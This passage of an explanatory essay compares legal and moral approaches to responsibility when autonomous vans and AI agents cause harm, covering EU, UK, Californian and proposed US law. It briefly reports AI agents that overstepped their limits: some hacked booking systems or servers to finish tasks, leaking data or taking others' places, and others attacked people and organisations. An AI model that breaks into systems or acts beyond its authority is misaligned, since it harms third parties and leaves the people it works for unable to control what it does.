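| Strict liability | Whoever the law names, such as the chain as the van's keeper | That the van injured her |
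| Product liability | The van's manufacturer or the developer | That the van was defective and the defect injured her |
| Employer's liability | The chain | That the supervisor did wrong in the course of his work |
| Compulsory insurance | The van's insurer | Whatever the law makes a condition of the insurance |
| Responsibility fixed by role | Nobody, unless the role includes a duty to pay | Nothing, because a regulator enforces the duties |

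Negligence is aimed at people who could have prevented the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A person is careless if he omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the chain could prevent one £50,000 collision a year by making its vans drive very slowly past every obstacle. It is careless not to do so if the late deliveries would cost it £40,000 a year, but not if they would cost £80,000. In the second case, the cyclist gets no compensation from the chain.

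Under strict liability, the chain has to pay for every collision. It would still make its vans crawl if that cost £40,000, because the collisions would cost more, but not if it cost £80,000, because they would cost less. So strict liability doesn't necessarily lead the chain to take more precautions than negligence does. It does make the chain pay for collisions that were too expensive to prevent, which seems fair because the chain benefits from the vans. But since the cyclist doesn't have to prove a mistake, the chain can pay her without explaining what went wrong. A negligence trial would bring out more of the facts, though many claims are settled privately, as Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family.

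Product liability applies to the companies that can change the software. It does little about the chain's decision to put one man in charge of ten vans, because that decision is not a defect in the van.

An employer's liability for its employees has an odd gap. The chain has to pay for the supervisor's negligence if he was watching football, but not if he was doing his best with ten screens, because then he did nothing wrong. Its own staffing was the problem in that case, but the cyclist would have to sue the chain separately for its own negligence. A court could close the gap by treating the software like an employee, much as Gervais and Nay's proposal would, and asking whether a careful human driver would have hit her.

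The law on acting for others is more useful when an AI agent deals with customers. An article on Mondaq explains that an agent may bind a business if the business's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. A business can also authorise an act afterwards by knowingly accepting its benefits. If the supermarket chain learns that its agent lied about a van's history but keeps the buyer's money, it will find it hard to disown the sale.

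Insurance is usually the quickest way to get a victim paid. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* notes that a British Act of 2018 confirmed the insurance industry's role in compensating people after accidents with automated vehicles. An insurer doesn't control the vans, but it can charge the chain more if each supervisor oversees ten of them instead of three. To set those prices well, it needs data on past accidents, and there is little for a new kind of machine. The insurer may investigate a crash to recover its money from the developer, but the cyclist may never see the results.

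### When the defective product is software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is a product liability law that counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the previous law, from 1985.

If the collision happened in an EU country and the van was defective, the cyclist could claim the full £50,000 from the van's manufacturer. If the defect was in the driving system that the manufacturer had built into the van, she could also claim it from the system's developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she could claim from the importer. The manufacturer would owe her the full amount even if the chain or the supervisor was also at fault, but it might owe less if she was at fault herself.

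In *Benavides v. Tesla*, by contrast, the Miami jury made Tesla pay compensation for 33% of a loss of about $129 million. Under the directive's rule, the maker of a defective car would owe the victims the whole loss and would have to pursue the driver for his share, a difference that matters most when the driver has no money.

The recitals in the Council of the European Union's text of the directive, which are numbered statements of purpose before the articles, address a premise of the argument for a responsibility gap. They say that a company that builds a product capable of developing "unexpected behaviour" should still be liable when that behaviour hurts someone. Matthias could correctly reply that this is liability without moral responsibility, but the cyclist would still be compensated. The recitals also say that a warning doesn't make a defective product safe, and that manufacturers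 should expect users' concentration to lapse. Telling drivers to watch the road would therefore give a carmaker only limited protection from liability.

The cyclist still has to prove that the van was defective, which could be difficult without access to the software. The European Union's directive tries to help claimants in two ways. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, but only by showing how its product works. The directive goes no further towards requiring an explanation, and the cyclist has to go to court to get one.

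A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence for certain products. The defence probably wouldn't help the van's manufacturer, since anybody could have tested the van with bicycles beside skips.

The directive leaves out many harms that autonomous systems cause. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, and it protects only human beings. The baker whose bank refused her a loan would have no claim under it, and neither would a company whose systems an AI agent broke into.

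### A company in place of the driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility by role. Ministers may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel "autonomously" and do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when nobody is watching it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The Act aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

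Under this definition, the supermarket chain's van has to be safe enough when no one is ready to press the stop button. The chain can't use the supervisor to make up for poor software, so a van that needs him to protect cyclists isn't safe enough.

Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", with general responsibility for keeping it up to that standard. According to SCL's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*, this will be the company that develops the car, or perhaps the software supplier, rather than an individual user. Ministers can also license operators for journeys with no one in charge inside the vehicle, and these operators would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The developer might then be responsible for how the van drives, and the chain for monitoring it. Both would need a good reputation and sound finances, and would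 be listed in a public register. The owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did not have to meet any such requirements.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driver's seat commits no offence because of the way the car drives while it is driving itself. They lose this protection if the car asks them to take over and they don't do so in time, or if they deliberately tamper with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it isn't authorised to. Even if they ignore a request to take over, the car must deal with the situation safely, much as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio thought the Tesla should have done. The Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, because Uber's test car still relied on her to watch the road.

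The Act is strongest on explanation. Ministers can require a company to hand over information or send a particular employee to answer questions, even if that employee has no other connection with the UK. A person who withholds or falsifies safety information faces up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if somebody then dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident the information would have warned about. The penalties don't apply to a company that reported the danger honestly and had an accident anyway. However, the answers go to ministers, and the cyclist would depend on them to pass anything on.

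The sections protecting the person in the driver's seat were not yet in force in the official text of August 2024, and much of the rest of the Act depends on regulations made by ministers.

### An excuse removed and a crime proposed

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is much narrower. According to Mondaq, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In California, then, neither the chain nor the developer could escape liability by saying that the van's software had acted by itself. But the law doesn't decide which of them should pay, and the cyclist would still have to prove that one of them was careless or that the van was defective.

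The AI Agent Accountability Act, which US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, responds to the difficulty of proving intent when an AI agent breaks into a computer. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place.

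On 9 November Dickinson Wright still described it as a bill that might pass, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new restrictions on AI.

Hawley predicts that developers would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train agents if they knew they would be liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) also argues that liability gives companies a financial reason to find risks before release. That incentive depends on victims finding out who harmed them. Suppose each break-in by an agent causes $1 million of damage, but victims trace only one in four to the agent's developer. The developer can then expect to pay an average of $250,000 per break-in, and may reject a precaution that costs more than that, even if it would prevent the full $1 million of damage. Liability works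 better if companies also have to report what their agents did.

Criminal law sometimes punishes carelessness. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and it would be strange to accept such a charge against a safety driver but not against an executive. Some people will still object to imprisoning a developer who merely "had reason to know" of a danger. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* points out that many existing offences require knowledge or wilfulness, so negligence isn't enough for a conviction.

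A bigger difficulty is defining "reasonable safeguards". Having people watch the agents may not be enough. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators in September that agents often act too fast and take too many actions for people to supervise in detail. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Courts would have to decide how good those monitors must be, and a safeguard that was reasonable last year may no longer be adequate.

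### Passing responsibility to the customer

While legislators try to make developers liable, some developers use contracts to shift liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes the updated commercial terms of one large AI provider, under which the business customer is "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Such terms can't take away the cyclist's claim, because she never signed them. The EU directive explicitly rules this out for defective products. But a contract can affect who ultimately pays. Suppose the developer pays her £50,000 and then recovers it from the chain under their contract. She is still compensated, but the developer, which could have corrected the software, has lost a reason to do so.

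The problem gets worse as the number of customers grows. If a software fault costs 100 customers £5,000 each a year, the total harm is £500,000 a year. A developer that could fix the fault for £200,000 would do so if it had to bear that harm. If the contracts pass the harm to the customers, none of them would pay £200,000 to save £5,000 a year. They could jointly threaten to change supplier, but a small business with a standard contract has little bargaining power.

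Providers have a reasonable argument for some of these terms. The provider of a general-purpose model can't see what every customer does with it, and a customer who gives an agent the password to a bank account has taken a risk that the provider didn't choose. A fair contract would make the customer responsible for the access it grants and the provider responsible for how the model tends to behave, but terms that hold the customer "solely" responsible remove the provider's share.

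Providers may also require customers by contract to keep a human reviewer, as Mondaq expects. The reviewer might catch some mistakes, but if they miss one, the provider can say the customer broke its promise. The clause could therefore build a moral crumple zone into the contract.

### Longer chains

An AI agent may depend on one company's model, another's software and a third's servers. Several recent proposals address how to assign responsibility among the companies involved.

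Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes going through five layers of human choice, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*. In the van's case, they might be:

- *Objective.* The developer decided how the software should weigh caution against punctuality.
- *Training.* The developer chose the pictures from which the software learned to recognise bicycles.
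- *Deployment.* The chain chose the streets and gave one supervisor ten vans.
- *Instructions.* The chain told the van where to deliver that afternoon.
- *Continuing care.* Both companies decided whether to investigate earlier near misses.

At each layer, Hilbert would have a court ask whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how much of the responsibility goes with it. Investigators would then have to look beyond the operator, and they would not need to decide whether the software has a mind.

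Hilbert acknowledges gaps in the framework. Victims may be unable to separate the contributions of several companies or see how their systems work, the systems may change after release, and lawsuits take years. He suggests that companies should sometimes have to prove they were careful, and points to Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, which can make one polluter pay for the entire cleanup when nobody can divide the harm among the polluters.

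Without that suggestion, the framework could make it harder for the cyclist to get compensation, because each company in the five layers could blame the other four. If she can collect full compensation from one of them, the companies can argue about their shares without her.

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard draw on medieval English law on animals to classify AI systems by how risky they are and whether anybody can be held accountable for them. They call a low-risk system with an owner, such as a city's information chatbot, a Pomeranian. A high-risk system with an owner, such as a self-driving car, is a pit bull and needs closer regulation. Low-risk systems without owners are foxes, which people largely tolerate, and high-risk ones are wolves.

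The comparison rightly treats the lack of an owner as a danger in itself. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that would record an agent's owner and permissions. They would help if websites turned away agents without them, though an attacker could forge or steal a tag. For agents that nobody can trace to a person, he suggests corporate-style liability and insurance pools, which raise the same difficulties as other forms of AI personhood.

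But the comparison doesn't settle who counts as the van's owner. The chain keeps the vans but can't retrain them. The developer can change every van overnight with an update, whereas a breeder can't alter a dog's temperament after selling it. The categories can also be hard to apply. Harvard Magazine presents the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but they were closer to escaped pit bulls, because everyone could name their owner.

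A working group of lawyers and technologists convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper in May 2026 on how well ordinary negligence law would handle AI agents. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a column by the deputy chief executive of the government technology agency GovTech, recounts one of the paper's examples. A woman tells her agent to book a class at midnight. Her data is on a server that is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks the server, and other people's personal information leaks. The agent's record of its reasoning shows it would normally have asked her first, but it decided she was asleep and the class might fill up.

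The people whose information leaked would have trouble with each step of a negligence claim. The model's developer had never heard of them, so a court might doubt that it owed them a duty of care. They would also have to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is difficult when a request to book a class led to a break-in. And they don't have the records they would need to show whether the woman's instruction, a missing safeguard or the model's training caused the harm.

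The second difficulty is shrinking. In August, Axios described an allegation from Australia that an agent had hacked a booking system to get its user into a full fitness class, taking somebody else's place. Developers who read about such cases can hardly claim that they couldn't have imagined the next one. The difficulty about records, which disclosure rules like the EU's are meant to solve, will last longer.

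The Business Times column warns against solving these problems with strict liability, arguing that a company has no incentive to test its agent if it pays the same whether or not it did. The payment for a single accident would be the same, but a well-tested agent should cause fewer accidents, so its maker should pay less over a year. The warning applies better to an industry fund that charges every company the same fee. It also applies to a company with so little money that one big claim would bankrupt it, since further claims would cost it nothing more.

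### What payment leaves undone

Suppose an insurer sends the cyclist £50,000 within a month. She still doesn't know why the van hit her or whether the other vans have the same fault, and no one has apologised. If everybody took reasonable care, it may seem that no one owes her anything more.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks that people can close AI's responsibility gap by taking responsibility they don't already bear. In *Can we Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), he compares this with consent. By saying yes, a patient makes it permissible for a surgeon to operate on her. Similarly, Kiener argues, a person can make herself answerable for a harm by declaring, before or after it happens, that she takes responsibility for it.

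Kiener rejects the stronger claim by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. His narrower claim is easier to defend. The supervisor's sister wouldn't deserve any blame for the collision even if she offered to take it. But the cyclist could hold the chain's head of transport to a promise to find out what went wrong and explain it.

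Kiener's view matters most if people are answerable only for what they could control and foresee, as Porter and colleagues hold. If answerability is strict, meaning that it doesn't require control or foresight, the people who caused the collision already owe the cyclist an account, and the head of transport is only acknowledging that obligation.

Trystan Goetze thinks that taking responsibility is not always voluntary and that some people have to do it. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Goetze argues that developers are "morally entangled" with the systems they build. Entanglement arises when it is unclear where one agent's doing ends and another's begins. If a small child pours gravy over a cousin at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up. We would think badly of them if they merely criticised the child, as a stranger at the next table might.

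According to Goetze, developers are in a similar position because their choices shape how a system responds. They choose the training data, decide what to reward, and judge when the system is ready. Even if they aren't to blame for a harm, they ought to apologise, explain, help the victim and correct the system. Goetze therefore thinks strict liability "solves the wrong problem", since it determines who pays but not how we should treat that person morally.

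Goetze adds that the same entanglement entitles developers to some credit when their systems do good. So if a developer advertises how many collisions its software has prevented, the cyclist can reasonably reply that it should also take some responsibility for the collision that broke her leg.

The account is less convincing about how much each person owes. Goetze thinks the reasons are stronger when the connection matters more to someone's identity, as being a parent usually does. An engineer who lives for her work would then owe the cyclist more than a colleague who cares only about his salary, although they wrote the same code. It would be better to base the duty on what each contributed and can still do. That would also put more of it on companies and their managers, since an engineer may not have permission to recall a van or even to write to the cyclist.

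Goetze distinguishes taking responsibility from accepting blame, in answer to the possible objection that it's unfair to ask anything of people who did nothing wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame him, but we'd find it disturbing if he felt no more than a bystander would. Sending him to prison would be plainly unjust, but asking him to speak to the parents is not, though it is demanding.

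Many corporate apologies fit the opposite complaint, that taking responsibility is empty because a company can easily apologize and carry on as before. The complaint does not apply to Goetze's version, which includes compensation and changes to the system, or to Kiener's if the person who makes the promise can keep it. To offer the cyclist more than sympathy, the head of transport would need access to the van's records and the authority to take vans off the road.

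The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers require a company to nominate someone to be responsible for the safety information it gives them, but the nominee must consent. If the company then gives false information, the nominee is also guilty of the offence unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. A manager who knows this has a strong reason to refuse the job until the company lets her see its test results.
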